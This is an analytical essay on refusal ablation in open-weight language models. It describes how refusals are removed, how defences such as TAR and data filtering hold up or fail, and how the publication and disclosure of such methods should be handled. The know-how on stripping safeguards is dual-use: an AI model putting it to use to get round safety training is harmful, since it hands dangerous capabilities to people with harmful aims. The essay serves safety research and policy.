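Where refusals work, removing them matters more in a more capable model. Dombrowski and colleagues found that the safety gap widened with size in models from 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters. The largest models still need expensive hardware, which keeps some people from running them. But as models improve, the same method gives access to more dangerous knowledge.

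An invented example shows how later models affect the argument that publication added little risk. Suppose that 1,000 people with harmful aims would have had an unrestricted model anyway, and that an easier method gives 10 more people access to one. With an early model, each person has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a serious incident that they couldn't have caused without it. With a later model, the chance is 1 in 100.

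| | Early model | Later model |
|---|---|---|
| Expected incidents from the 1,000 | 0.01 | 10 |
| Expected incidents from the extra 10 | 0.0001 | 0.1 |
| Increase due to the easier method | 1% | 1% |

The expected number of extra incidents is 1,000 times larger with the later model, although the method adds 1% to the risk in both cases and so would look marginal by percentage alone. Scientific benefits that easily justified the smaller number of incidents might not justify the larger one.

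The number of extra users may fall because fine-tuning has become easier. By the time the later model appears, perhaps only two people depend on ablation. They may also be less determined than the rest, since they would have given up without it. If each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing an incident instead of 1 in 100, ablation adds 0.002 expected incidents. That is a fiftieth of the figure in the table, but still 20 times the figure for the early model.

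The increase in harm per person matters only if the method adds users. For a leading open model with fine-tuned versions in circulation, it may add almost none. If it adds none, it adds no harm, however capable the model becomes. Arditi and colleagues' argument therefore remains fairly strong for popular models and determined people, even when the stakes are high.

The argument that publication added little risk is weaker for people with little skill or patience. An easier method of removing refusals probably added mostly casual users, few of whom could have done much with the advice of a 2024 chatbot. Lack of skill is less of an obstacle when a model can do more of the work or guide a beginner through it. Hong and colleagues' trial suggests that models had not clearly reached that point in biology by mid-2025. If they do reach it, these additional users could become a much larger part of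 the danger than they were when the researchers decided to publish.

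## 2024 to 2026: what can be claimed about the safeguards of open-weight models

More capable open models would be less worrying if their safeguards were tamper-resistant, meaning that they survived deliberate changes to the weights. Refusal training had very little tamper resistance in the 13 chat models that Arditi and colleagues tested in 2024. Researchers have since proposed stronger safeguards, but several also failed when outsiders tested them. The best results so far come from leaving dangerous knowledge out of a model, which doesn't depend on refusal.

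### What the 2024 result covers

Refusal ablation threatens only open-weight models, because users of a closed model can't reach its weights or activations, as Dombrowski and colleagues point out. The 2024 result therefore isn't evidence that a model on a company's servers is easy to jailbreak, unless somebody steals its weights.

Arditi and colleagues also warned that their findings might not hold for models they hadn't tested, especially larger, proprietary or future ones. The claim about a single pattern has since needed some correction. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) studied 11 sets of requests that a model might decline, including requests that were harmful, too vague to answer or impossible for the model to fulfill. In one of Google's Gemma models, the patterns behind these refusals differed a good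 deal. When the pattern for safety refusals was suppressed, refusals of harmful requests fell sharply, but the models still declined roughly 30–50% of the vague or impossible requests.

Refusal is therefore more complicated than the title of the 2024 paper suggests, but this does little for safety. A chatbot may still refuse questions that assume it is human, such as what it ate for breakfast, but this doesn't make it safer if it will help with fraud.

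The practical part of the result has held up better. In *Fool's Gold*, Russinovich (2026) removed the refusals of eight models from five families, the largest model having 122 billion parameters. The simplest form of ablation doesn't always work on newer models, but he found a version that worked on each of these. He had screened for models that attackers could exploit, so his eight successes don't give a fair estimate of the success rate across all models. But he also reports that ablated versions of nearly every popular open model appear within days of its release.

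The 2024 experiments did not test safeguards that limit a model's abilities, which Dombrowski and colleagues distinguish from those that train it to decline. For example, developers can keep documents about biological weapons out of the training data, and refusal ablation can't bring out knowledge that the model never acquired.

### One model, two success rates

The measured success of an attack can depend heavily on whether testers use the model's default system prompt, a set of standing instructions that comes before the user's first message. Arditi and colleagues tested six of their ablated models on HarmBench, a public benchmark, using 159 harmful requests and a classifier that decided whether each attack had succeeded. Under HarmBench's rules, testers should use the default system prompt. The attack on the smallest Llama-2 model succeeded for 22.6% of the requests with that prompt and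 79.9% without it.

| Ablated model | Attack success with the default system prompt | Attack success without it |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 22.6% | 79.9% |
| Llama-2 13B | 6.9% | 61.0% |
| Llama-2 70B | 4.4% | 62.9% |
| Qwen 7B | 79.2% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 14B | 84.3% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 72B | 78.0% | 79.2% |

With the system prompt, attacks on the largest Qwen model succeeded about 18 times as often as attacks on the largest Llama-2 model, but without it only about 1.3 times as often. A developer could truthfully have reported that fewer than one in 20 attacks on Llama-2 70B worked with the prompt, and readers would have been badly misled about how safe the model was to release.

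HarmBench's rule makes sense for a hosted chatbot, whose users can't remove the company's instructions. But anyone who runs an open-weight model can leave out the default prompt, as Arditi and colleagues noted when they published both sets of figures. Llama-2's default prompt contains explicit safety guidelines and Qwen's is minimal, but their further tests suggested that the wording explained only part of the gap between the two families. A tester who had seen only the Qwen results would have had no reason to expect such a large effect in Llama-2.

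Even the 79.9% success rate is a minimum, because it comes from a single attack that its inventors thought they had probably not perfected. Attackers' best results can only improve as people find new methods. When a developer reports that attacks succeed 5% of the time, the figure covers only the attacks the developer tried.

### Training models to go on refusing

Arditi and colleagues had hoped that publication would lead to sturdier safety training, and researchers at Meta soon used the finding that way. In *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training* (2024), Yu and colleagues argued that many prompt attacks work by weakening the same internal pattern. If so, a developer can suppress the pattern during training and teach the model to refuse anyway, instead of inventing thousands of deceptive prompts to train against. In tests on three models, this made a wide range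 of attacks less successful and took much less computing than earlier methods of training against attacks.

*Turning the Spell Around* (Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that takes even less compute and permanently strengthens the refusal pattern instead of suppressing it. The Yi 6B model refused 99.5% of harmful requests, up from 81.3%. On one set of deceptive prompts, attacks on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model succeeded 36.7% of the time, down from 90.7%. The smallest Qwen model complied with 91.4% of harmless requests, down from 98.6%. The method could also restore refusals in Eric Hartford's uncensored Dolphin models.

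These results are reassuring for companies that host models and for people who use an open model as released. They are much less relevant to whether safeguards survive changes to the weights, because resistance to prompts is a poor predictor of resistance to tampering. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) tested a defence that disrupts a model's internal activations when it receives a harmful request. The defended model resisted jailbreak prompts at first, but after fine-tuning attacks, jailbreaks succeeded 84.8% of the time, compared with 72.5% for the same model with ordinary refusal training.

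### Training against simulated tampering

Tamirisa and colleagues designed TAR to make safeguards withstand fine-tuning. They start with a model that already has a safeguard. During training, they repeatedly simulate a short fine-tuning attack, measure how far it has undone the safeguard, and adjust the original weights so that a similar attack would undo less of it. Training also penalises any loss of the model's ordinary abilities.

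The choice of training objective made a large difference. With an objective adapted from earlier work, the model learnt to resist only the opening steps of an attack, and the simulated attacker soon recovered. Training with a different objective eventually blocked the whole attack.

The researchers used TAR mainly to suppress knowledge relevant to weapons in Meta's Llama-3 8B. They measured this with multiple-choice questions on closely related expert topics, where guessing would score 25%. The unprotected model scored 70.5% on the biosecurity questions. An existing technique for removing such knowledge reduced the score to 31.2%, but it then averaged 64.9% across 26 fine-tuning attacks. With TAR, the score was 28.1% before the attacks and 35.2% after them. The scores for chemistry and computer security stayed even closer to the 25% expected from guessing.

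This protection lowered scores on general knowledge by an average of 10.6 percentage points, probably more than most developers would accept. TAR was much less effective at protecting refusals, the safeguard at issue in 2024. After tampering, jailbreaks succeeded 63.9% of the time, only 8.6 points less often than with ordinary refusal training. The model's score on a test of conversation dropped from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10.

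Averages can also make a defence look better than it is. Suppose 25 attacks leave a model at 27% on a knowledge test, and one attack brings it back to 70%. The average is about 28.7%, which looks close to guessing, but an attacker needs only the one attack that works. Tamirisa and colleagues did report results for each attack separately, and they acknowledged that TAR was weaker against some kinds of fine-tuning than others.

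They also limited their claim to attackers who do a modest amount of fine-tuning, typically 500 steps, where each step is one small adjustment of the weights. They left out attackers who use deceptive prompts, and they did not test refusal ablation.

In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) examined how researchers test such defences. They agreed that open models need safeguards beyond refusal training, and noted that policymakers were looking for ways to hold developers liable for later harm. After several case studies, however, they cautioned against relying too much on existing methods. They found that defences are very hard to test properly, and that a test can easily make a safeguard look more durable than it is.

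A test attack tuned for the original model may fail on the defended one until testers adjust it, and a real attacker could make the same adjustment. Russinovich concludes that testers should prepare new attacks for each defended model. When an attack failed to remove a model's refusals, he looked for a stronger one rather than crediting the defence.

Kuo, Yadav and Smith (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, found that several defences, including TAR, failed against simple attacks. They also proposed a defence that trains a model against simulated ablation. According to Russinovich, variants of ablation still got past this defence 49–68% of the time in its own evaluation.

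A defence that turns a few minutes' work into several days' would discourage the casual users whom easier methods brought in, but only from breaking it themselves. As in Nanda's argument about fine-tuning, one patient person could break the defence and upload the result for everyone else.

### Leaving the knowledge out

A safeguard that removes knowledge from a model is more likely to last, because an attacker must put that knowledge back. Developers can try to remove the knowledge after pre-training, which researchers call unlearning, or filter it out of the data beforehand.

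Unlearning has worked poorly so far. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples reversed unlearning. Such quick recovery suggests that the knowledge had mostly stayed in the weights and the model had only stopped using it.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, instead filtered documents relevant to biological threats out of the training data. They trained models from scratch on what remained and compared them with models trained on unfiltered data. The filtered models did much worse on tests of knowledge about biological threats and about as well on unrelated subjects. They also substantially resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on text about biological threats, 20 times the usual length of the attacks on TAR.

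This is the strongest evidence for any of these defences, but it applies to a narrow kind of harm. According to Bengio and colleagues, filtering seems to work better against complex misuse, such as weapons development, than against simple misuse, such as offensive text. It would do little about fraud or harassment, which mostly require ordinary writing skills. Some dangerous knowledge is also too useful to remove, such as the programming ability that customers pay for, which can help with cyberattacks.

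Filtering can also miss harmful documents. Bengio and colleagues note that the datasets for leading models are so large that developers can't easily be sure of removing every one. O'Brien and colleagues found that a filtered model could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, for example through a search tool. Filtering may therefore do little to hinder someone who already has good sources, though it would considerably hinder someone who relied on the model's own knowledge. Because filtering happens before pre-training, it can't protect models already in circulation.

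Most tests of tamper resistance have focused on fine-tuning. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* (2026) argues that this is too narrow, because people who run a model themselves can manipulate its prompts or internal activations with far fewer resources and without changing the weights. The paper tests three open models, including one given safety training during pre-training, against such methods. In principle, filtering should withstand changes to the activations better than refusal training does, because those changes add no knowledge. Prompts remain a weak point for filtering because they can add knowledge.

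### Letting refusals go and spoiling the answers

In *Fool's Gold*, Russinovich assumes that attackers will succeed in removing a model's refusals. He trains the model to behave normally as released, but to give wrong answers to dangerous requests once somebody ablates its refusals. These answers are meant to stay fluent and confident but contain at least one critical error. The idea comes from computer security, where defenders plant fake documents and passwords to mislead intruders.

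During training, Russinovich simulates ablation and teaches the model the false answers only in that state. Other parts of the training preserve the model's refusals and harmless answers in the normal state. To test the simulation's effect, he taught models a harmless marker phrase, either under simulated ablation or through ordinary training. Models that learnt the phrase under simulated ablation produced it in 0.55% of responses before a real ablation and 99.98% afterwards. Models that learnt it through ordinary training produced it in 78.31% of responses before and 0.14% afterwards.

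Seven of the eight models met the criteria he had set in advance. After ablation, 51–90% of their answers to hazardous chemical and biological requests contained a fatal flaw, meaning the procedure would fail as written. This was 27–84 percentage points more than for ablated versions without the defence. The eighth model reached 20%, half the required rate.

The comparison with undefended models is necessary because ablated models make many mistakes even without a defence. OpenAI's undefended gpt-oss-20b gave fatally flawed answers 45% of the time. A test that only checks whether a model complied would count all of those answers as successful attacks. Russinovich notes that such a test would also rate his defended models as almost 100% jailbroken, although many of their answers are useless to an attacker.

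The defence would hinder a patient attacker much more on some models than on others. By combining many answers to the same request, Russinovich could reconstruct a fully correct procedure for 8.3% of the prompts he tried on one model and 62.5% on another. Outside information weakened the defence considerably. The defence has no effect on someone who gets round the refusals with a deceptive prompt, and it is no use if an undefended version of the same model is already public.

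The size of the benefit is also uncertain. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 made the main judgements about which answers were fatally flawed. A weapons specialist confirmed 85.7% of those verdicts in a sample but also found fatal flaws in many answers that GPT-4.1 had passed. Adjusting for the specialist's stricter standard roughly halved the estimated benefit.

An error in a procedure, such as a changed quantity or temperature, could cause an accident. In an audit of 448 answers, 6.9% of those from defended models were potentially more hazardous because of their errors, compared with 1.3% of the flawed answers from undefended models. Many people who download ablated models have no harmful purpose, and they might get confident falsehoods without knowing why. Russinovich accepts that a developer would need to warn them.

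All of these results come from Russinovich's own tests. He has not released a defended model, so other researchers would have to build one before attacking it. TAR's record is a good reason to wait for such attacks before relying on *Fool's Gold*.

### Assuming that the safeguards will go

A developer that can't count on a safeguard to last can instead measure what the model could do without it. OpenAI did this before it released the gpt-oss models. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) describes how OpenAI's researchers acted as a well-resourced attacker would, removing the model's tendency to refuse and training it to be as capable as possible in biology and computer security.

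The altered model did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had placed below its "High" danger level in both fields. It might have added slightly, but not substantially, to the biological capabilities already available from other open-weight models. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the models.

This approach avoids the main problem with robustness figures because its conclusion doesn't depend on any safeguard lasting. But OpenAI's researchers could only use the methods available in 2025, while attackers can keep the weights and try better methods for years. OpenAI also set its own danger level and ran its own tests. The comparison with other open models could let small increases in risk add up over successive releases, though a fixed danger level helps limit this if the company doesn't change it.

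A worst-case test is useful only if the developer runs it before release and is willing to act on a bad result. Developers vary widely in whether they do this. Dombrowski and colleagues noted in 2025 that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had not reported safety evaluations for any of its models, including R1.

In their November 2025 update, Bengio and colleagues judged that technical methods for reducing the risks of open-weight models "remain immature". The full *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published three months later, concluded that the safeguards of open-weight models are easier to remove than those of closed models.

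Bengio and colleagues estimated that the best open models were less than a year behind the best closed ones. They also reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had added protections to new closed models in 2025, because the companies couldn't rule out through testing that the models would help people make biological weapons. If the gap stayed the same, open models would reach a similar level of capability during 2026. Many of the added protections, such as real-time monitoring, couldn't be enforced on a downloaded copy.

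### What a robustness claim has to state

A developer who claims that an open model is "robust" should first specify what access attackers have, because the word alone gives readers almost nothing to check. For an open-weight release, the developer should assume that attackers can change the weights and activations, leave out the system prompt and bring in information from elsewhere. Results for people who can only type prompts are worth reporting, but they don't show how well the safeguards withstand attackers with this wider access.

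The claim also needs to state the attacker's budget of computing, time and skill. Tamirisa and colleagues assumed that an attacker wouldn't spend a significant fraction of the cost of pre-training, because an attacker with that much to spend could train a model without safeguards instead. That is a sensible upper limit, but it is far above the 500 steps used in most of their tests. Budgets also go out of date as attacks get cheaper, as fine-tuning did between 2022 and 2024.

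The developer should list the attacks tried and report the highest success rate as well as the average. Readers need to know whether the testers adapted each attack to the defended model, and whether the attack worked on an undefended version, because an attack that fails on both is no evidence that the defence works.

Finally, the claim should state how often the model complies after an attack, how often its answers are correct and usable, and how much the safeguard reduces the model's abilities for ordinary users. Tamirisa and colleagues point out that a developer could make a model extremely tamper-resistant by overwriting its weights with random noise, but the model would be useless.

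TAR's biosecurity tests, for example, covered 26 kinds of fine-tuning attack, most of them 500 steps long. After these attacks, a protected model with 8 billion parameters answered an average of 35.2% of the questions correctly. An unprotected model answered 70.5% correctly, and guessing would have scored 25%. The protection lowered the model's score on a test of other knowledge by 12.6 percentage points. The researchers did not test attacks that alter a model without fine-tuning it. At least some of the attacks that later broke TAR involved no fine-tuning, so they do not contradict these results. A developer who read this summary in 2024 would have known that TAR came with no assurance against refusal ablation.

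## 2025 and 2026: what later authors released, and which publication rules follow

While some researchers worked on sturdier safeguards, others kept studying how to remove refusals. They faced much the same decision as Arditi and colleagues did in April 2024, but they often had to decide whether to release altered models as well as a finding and code. Most defended their choices by pointing to what was already public, but they disagreed about which parts to hold back.

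### Weights, code and licences

In *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods*, Young (2025) compared four public tools for refusal ablation on 16 chat models. He uploaded altered versions of some models with permissive licences, and offered altered versions of models with restrictive licences to verified researchers on request. He also published his test results, configurations and the refusal directions.

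Young argued that the tools, tutorials and ready-made models were already public, so his study gave a determined adversary "no additional capability". That is probably true of a determined adversary, who could have tried all four tools, but it is less clear for other people, because the study helps readers choose a tool with less trial and error.

He also appealed to Kerckhoffs's principle, a rule in cryptography that a system should stay secure even if everything about it except the key is public. He wrote that a safeguard is only "a speed bump" if a tutorial is enough to remove it. The principle is good advice for designing safeguards, but it doesn't show that publishing an attack is harmless while the weak design is still in use. A weak safeguard also has some value, since many people evidently didn't get past this one until a programmer automated the method in late 2025.

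Sorting models by licence is easy and keeps the researcher out of legal trouble, but what a developer permits has little to do with how dangerous an altered model would be. Under this policy, the researcher releases a very capable model to everyone if its licence is permissive, yet withholds a weak one if its licence is restrictive.

In November 2026 Young followed up with *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, for which he made 46 altered models from ten originals. He found that other people had already published versions without refusals for nine of the ten. He released 36 of his models openly.

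OLMo-2-32B was the only original model without a public altered version, and Young put his five altered versions of it behind a gate. The gate approves every request automatically, but it requires a Hugging Face account and gives him the user's contact details. He acknowledged that it "does not limit who can obtain the weights". At most, it might deter people who don't want to leave a record.

He released none of his five versions of Gemma-2-27B. Google's policy for that model forbids attempts to circumvent safety filters, and he couldn't confirm that it allowed him to share the results.

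The strictest restrictions therefore applied to a model that anyone could already download without refusals. OLMo-2-32B, the release that probably added the most to what was already available, has an access gate that doesn't keep anyone out. If prior availability justifies releasing a model, OLMo-2-32B is the one that should have been withheld.

Young had scientific reasons for releasing the weights. Other researchers can repeat his tests on exactly the same models, which matters because some models came out slightly different when he rebuilt them on other hardware. People who design defences can also test them against fixed models. But he could have served both groups by sharing the OLMo models on request, as he had offered to do with other models a year earlier.

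In *How Fragile Is Safety Alignment at Frontier Scale?*, Shi, Chen and Shen (2026) studied refusal ablation on a model with 320 billion parameters, more than four times as large as any in the 2024 paper. The altered weights were public, but the researchers withheld their code, the refusal direction and the prompts they had used to find it. They reasoned that the code would work on other models of the same type, whereas the weights are only one altered model.

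This distinction seems right. An altered model is useful only to people who want that model, while a tool can also be used on future models, and the jump in uploads after automation suggests that tools matter a great deal. Shi and colleagues acknowledged that other researchers must rebuild the code from a written description before checking the results. They also accepted that the paper was "not cost-neutral", because the description contains engineering detail that would help an attacker.

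Their defence is weak where it lists the altered model among the things available before the paper, because their own organisation, OrcaRouter, had uploaded it. If authors can count their own earlier releases as prior availability, they can justify almost anything by publishing it in two stages.

### Interpretability tools with parts removed

At least one laboratory has held back part of an interpretability release for safety reasons. Goodfire, which builds interpretability tools, trained sparse autoencoders on two of Meta's Llama models. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that breaks a model's activations into a large set of features, many of which correspond to a recognisable topic or style. Users can strengthen a feature to steer the model, for example to make it talk like a pirate.

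Goodfire removed features that corresponded to harmful content. McGrath, Balsam and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B*, reported removing about 30% of the features for the 8-billion-parameter model and 3.5% for the 70-billion-parameter one. Both figures include "dead" features, so the share removed for safety was smaller. Most of the harmful features related to graphic descriptions of crime, which the autoencoders had picked up from the chat data used in training.

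Goodfire at first offered the tools through its own service, where it could filter what users typed and what the model answered. In January 2025 it released the autoencoders themselves. On the larger one's page, it said that it had removed "toxic features" and that safety researchers could ask for them.

McGrath and colleagues didn't think that openly releasing such tools for the leading open models of the time would meaningfully affect the risk from, for example, biological weapons, because the models weren't capable enough. They removed the features anyway as a precaution, and lost little by doing so, since an autoencoder with some features missing is still useful for most research. Arditi and colleagues couldn't do the same, because their finding concerned a single pattern and without it they would have had nothing to publish.

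The precaution probably gave little protection once the tools were public. Refusal ablation doesn't need an autoencoder, and anyone with the weights of a Llama model can train another autoencoder on it. *Llama Scope* (2024) had already released 256 of them for the 8-billion-parameter model.

Two large developers of open models have since released similar tools. Google DeepMind (2025) presented Gemma Scope 2 as a way to study jailbreaks and refusal mechanisms, among other things. Alibaba's Qwen team released the tools described in *Qwen-Scope* (2026). Qwen's notice on one of the download pages strictly prohibits using them to interfere with a model's capabilities for non-scientific purposes. The notice may give the company grounds to complain after misuse, but it can't prevent misuse on a user's own computer.

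### Releasing what someone else has already released

Young's treatment of the other nine models comes close to a general rule, which is to release something if someone else already has.

There is a good case for allowing release when an unrestricted version of the same quality is already public. A second version gives people almost nothing they couldn't already download, but a researcher may need that particular version to repeat an experiment. The rule is also easy to apply, because an hour of searching is enough to find out whether a public version exists, while judging how much harm a model will do takes longer. It also avoids secrecy that only inconveniences honest people.

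The argument that a new release adds little risk works only if the earlier release is a substitute for it. If the public version of a model still refuses 40 of 100 harmful requests and the new version refuses five, some users who gave up on the first would keep using the second, so the new release adds some risk. Young claimed only that comparable models existed, not that they were equally effective, and he had tested public versions of just five of the nine original models.

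The more serious objection is that small increases add up when everybody follows the rule, because each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. If each publication lets 5% more people remove a model's refusals than the last, the number roughly doubles after 15 publications (1.05¹⁵ ≈ 2.08). In the January 2025 edition of their report, Bengio and colleagues called this a "boiling frog" scenario and warned that it could end in the release of an unacceptably dangerous technology.

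The justifications for publishing in this field seem to form a chain. Arditi and colleagues cited the fine-tuning studies of 2023, Young cited Arditi and colleagues and later tools, and Shi and colleagues cited the 2024 method and an altered model that was already online. None of these citations is wrong, but each made the next one easier to write.

The rule also leaves the most important decision, whether to release something first, to the least cautious person, because nobody who follows the rule can go first. Once one person ignores it, everyone else is allowed to release too.

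Bengio and colleagues propose fixing a tolerable level of total risk first and then judging each addition against it. In the example, an author would compare the fifteenth publication with the situation before the first, and see that it was part of a 108% increase. This is the right comparison, but it is hard to apply when the authors are scattered researchers and hobbyists. A company can set a limit for its own models, but no one sets a limit for everybody who studies refusal, and nobody has a good measure of the total risk. NeurIPS's *2023 Ethics Guidelines for Reviewers* (2023) acknowledge the same difficulty, noting that impact often comes from many papers together and is therefore hard to attribute to any one of them.

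Another reply is that small steps add up only if they add some risk, and the hundredth unrestricted copy of a popular Llama model may add practically none. I think this is right about copies of the same model, but not about better methods, easier tools, or the first altered version of a model, because each of those can reach new people.

A defender of the rule could also say, with good reason, that the total depends mostly on the developers who release ever more capable weights. A developer's decision to release a model determines how much an altered version could do, however many people alter it. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers compare each open model with existing tools and closed models, and test again after any material change, but they warn that a comparison made at release doesn't settle how much harm may follow. Their example is DeepSeek-R1, whose stronger reasoning makes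 misuse more feasible if somebody gets past its safeguards. Assessing a method when it is published has the same problem, because the method goes on working on later models that its authors never assessed.

The harm from withholding work also accumulates. If every group withholds a little code, each paper becomes slightly harder to check, and after 15 papers it may be unclear which results are reliable. A sensible version of the rule would therefore allow a release when someone unconnected with the authors has published an equally effective version of the same model. For methods and tools, authors would have to compare the new work with what was public on a fixed date rather than with last month's paper.

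### What a developer can do with a warning

NeurIPS, the conference that accepted the refusal paper, had adopted computer security's custom of warning the maker of a flawed system before publicizing the flaw. Under its Code of Ethics, authors who expose a security vulnerability should follow the "responsible disclosure procedures of the system owners". NeurIPS (2023) announced the code in April of that year, so it was in force when Arditi and colleagues wrote their post.

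That instruction assumes that the system's owner can repair it, but Meta could not repair copies of Llama 2 on other people's computers. A developer could publish a corrected model, but anyone who wanted the uncorrected one would keep it. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) likewise argues that open-weight releases are irreversible, so everything a developer does before release matters more.

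A warning can still help with the next model. The developer can test that model against the new attack, try a different kind of safety training, or decide to keep the weights private. A few weeks' notice is useful if a release is imminent, but much less so if no defence exists. The Meta researchers published their training against this weakness about five months after the post, so a 90-day notice period, for example, would have ended before then.

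Warnings work better when someone controls how files are shared. *Steering Vectors are an Adversarial Attack Surface* (2026) describes an attack that exploits steering vectors, small files that people share to change how a model behaves. It also presents a defence, and argues for publishing early, while few people share such files, so that the maintainers of the sharing tools, who can screen new files, have time to add checks. Young also contacted maintainers before publishing, but he was consulting the people who wrote the refusal-removal tools about his test methods. He reported finding no new vulnerability in a particular model that would have called for coordinated disclosure.

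Longpre and colleagues (2025) proposed a better system for reporting flaws in general-purpose AI. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute, flaws go unreported because researchers face barriers and lack legal protection. Longpre and colleagues would require providers to offer "safe harbours" that protect people who do safety research. They also want guidance on evaluation by outsiders and central infrastructure for disclosing flaws. Governments would give priority to buying systems that outsiders have evaluated.

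A central channel would have suited refusal ablation quite well, because the weakness affected 13 models from several developers, and without one the researchers would have had to contact each developer. Safe harbours matter less for open weights, which anyone can test without asking permission. They might still have helped Young, who withheld his Gemma models because of the developer's terms.

Under the rest of the NeurIPS code, authors should release high-risk models with safeguards, such as making users accept a code of conduct. They should also provide enough information for others to reproduce the results, which can include code and weights. These duties don't conflict for most research, but they do for refusal ablation, because reproducing the result means producing a model without refusals.

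The conference's checklist for authors also has a gap, since its question about safeguards covers "data or models that have a high risk for misuse" but not methods. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) answered that the question did not apply because it was releasing only code for steering models. That is a fair reading of the question, and a paper introducing a new way to remove refusals could give the same answer.

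The reviewers' guidelines are more demanding. Under them, reviewers would expect a new attack that might give malicious people an unbalanced advantage to come with defences or other mitigations, as is standard in computer security. But a conference can enforce its rules only on submitted papers, and the forum post had made the method public before any reviewer could have read the refusal paper.

### Three rules for April 2024

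Arditi and colleagues could have followed at least three different rules.

One rule is to **publish everything**. They roughly followed it by including the demonstration notebook, though following it to the letter would also have meant uploading altered models. Science loses nothing under this rule, because readers can check the claim for themselves. But people with little skill got a working example on the first day. The rule also applies however capable the model is, so following it would mean publishing an attack on a model that really could help somebody build a weapon.

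Publishing the finding but delaying the code and the notebook would probably have slowed hobbyists by days or weeks rather than months. A competent programmer could have rebuilt the method from a description, and Andy Zou's group already had a public demonstration of its own. I doubt the delay would have noticeably affected the automated tool of late 2025.

Withholding the notebook would also have done little harm to science, because most of the scientific value lay in the finding. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* reviews later defences and lists several that build on the finding. The Meta researchers' training cut the success of an attack on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from 53% to 10%, and another method cut attack success by about 95%. The designers of these defences needed the finding but could have managed without the notebook, although it may have saved them time. Withholding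 the finding itself would have done far more harm, because it would have delayed this work until another group published the finding.

Readers would have found it harder to check the claim in the meantime, which mattered because Zou and others were disputing how new and how effective the method was. The researchers could have reduced this problem by giving the code to reviewers and other interpretability groups on request. To delay release rather than withhold the code indefinitely, they would also have needed to say when the delay would end, such as when the full paper appeared or after developers had had time to test their next models.

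This rule achieves more when the method is harder to rebuild. It would have gained little time in April 2024, but it may gain more for the method of Shi and colleagues, which took considerable engineering to apply to a very large model.

**Researchers should estimate how many people want to do something, as well as whether they already can.** The post's ethics section showed that people could already remove refusals, but not how many wanted to and hadn't. Some evidence was easy to find, since hobbyists had been uploading uncensored models for a year. Counting uploads, reading hobbyists' forums and asking people why they hadn't fine-tuned a model would have given a rough estimate in a few days.

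A rough estimate can still be useful. Suppose 2,000 people want an unrestricted version of a model and can't make one. If 60% of them would be satisfied with a version already online, 800 are left, and if a quarter of those would use an easier method, publication adds 200 users. If 95% would be satisfied with a version already online, publication adds only 25. The researchers could have investigated that percentage by checking which models already had unrestricted versions.

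Apart from a delay, this would have done very little harm to science. The researchers might then have written in April that more people would now remove refusals, instead of claiming that there was no new risk. They might also have left out the notebook. They still couldn't have known that an automated tool would appear 18 months later, or how many people would use it, but they might have asked what would happen if someone built one.

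High demand alone would have been a poor reason to suppress the finding. Many people who want a model without refusals want to write fiction or are tired of being lectured, and people could do only limited damage with the models of April 2024. A decision about publication has to account for both demand and what the altered model could do. The evidence available then favoured publishing the finding and holding back the notebook for a while. With a much more capable open model, the same number of new users could justify a longer delay, or a private warning to developers before they release the weights.
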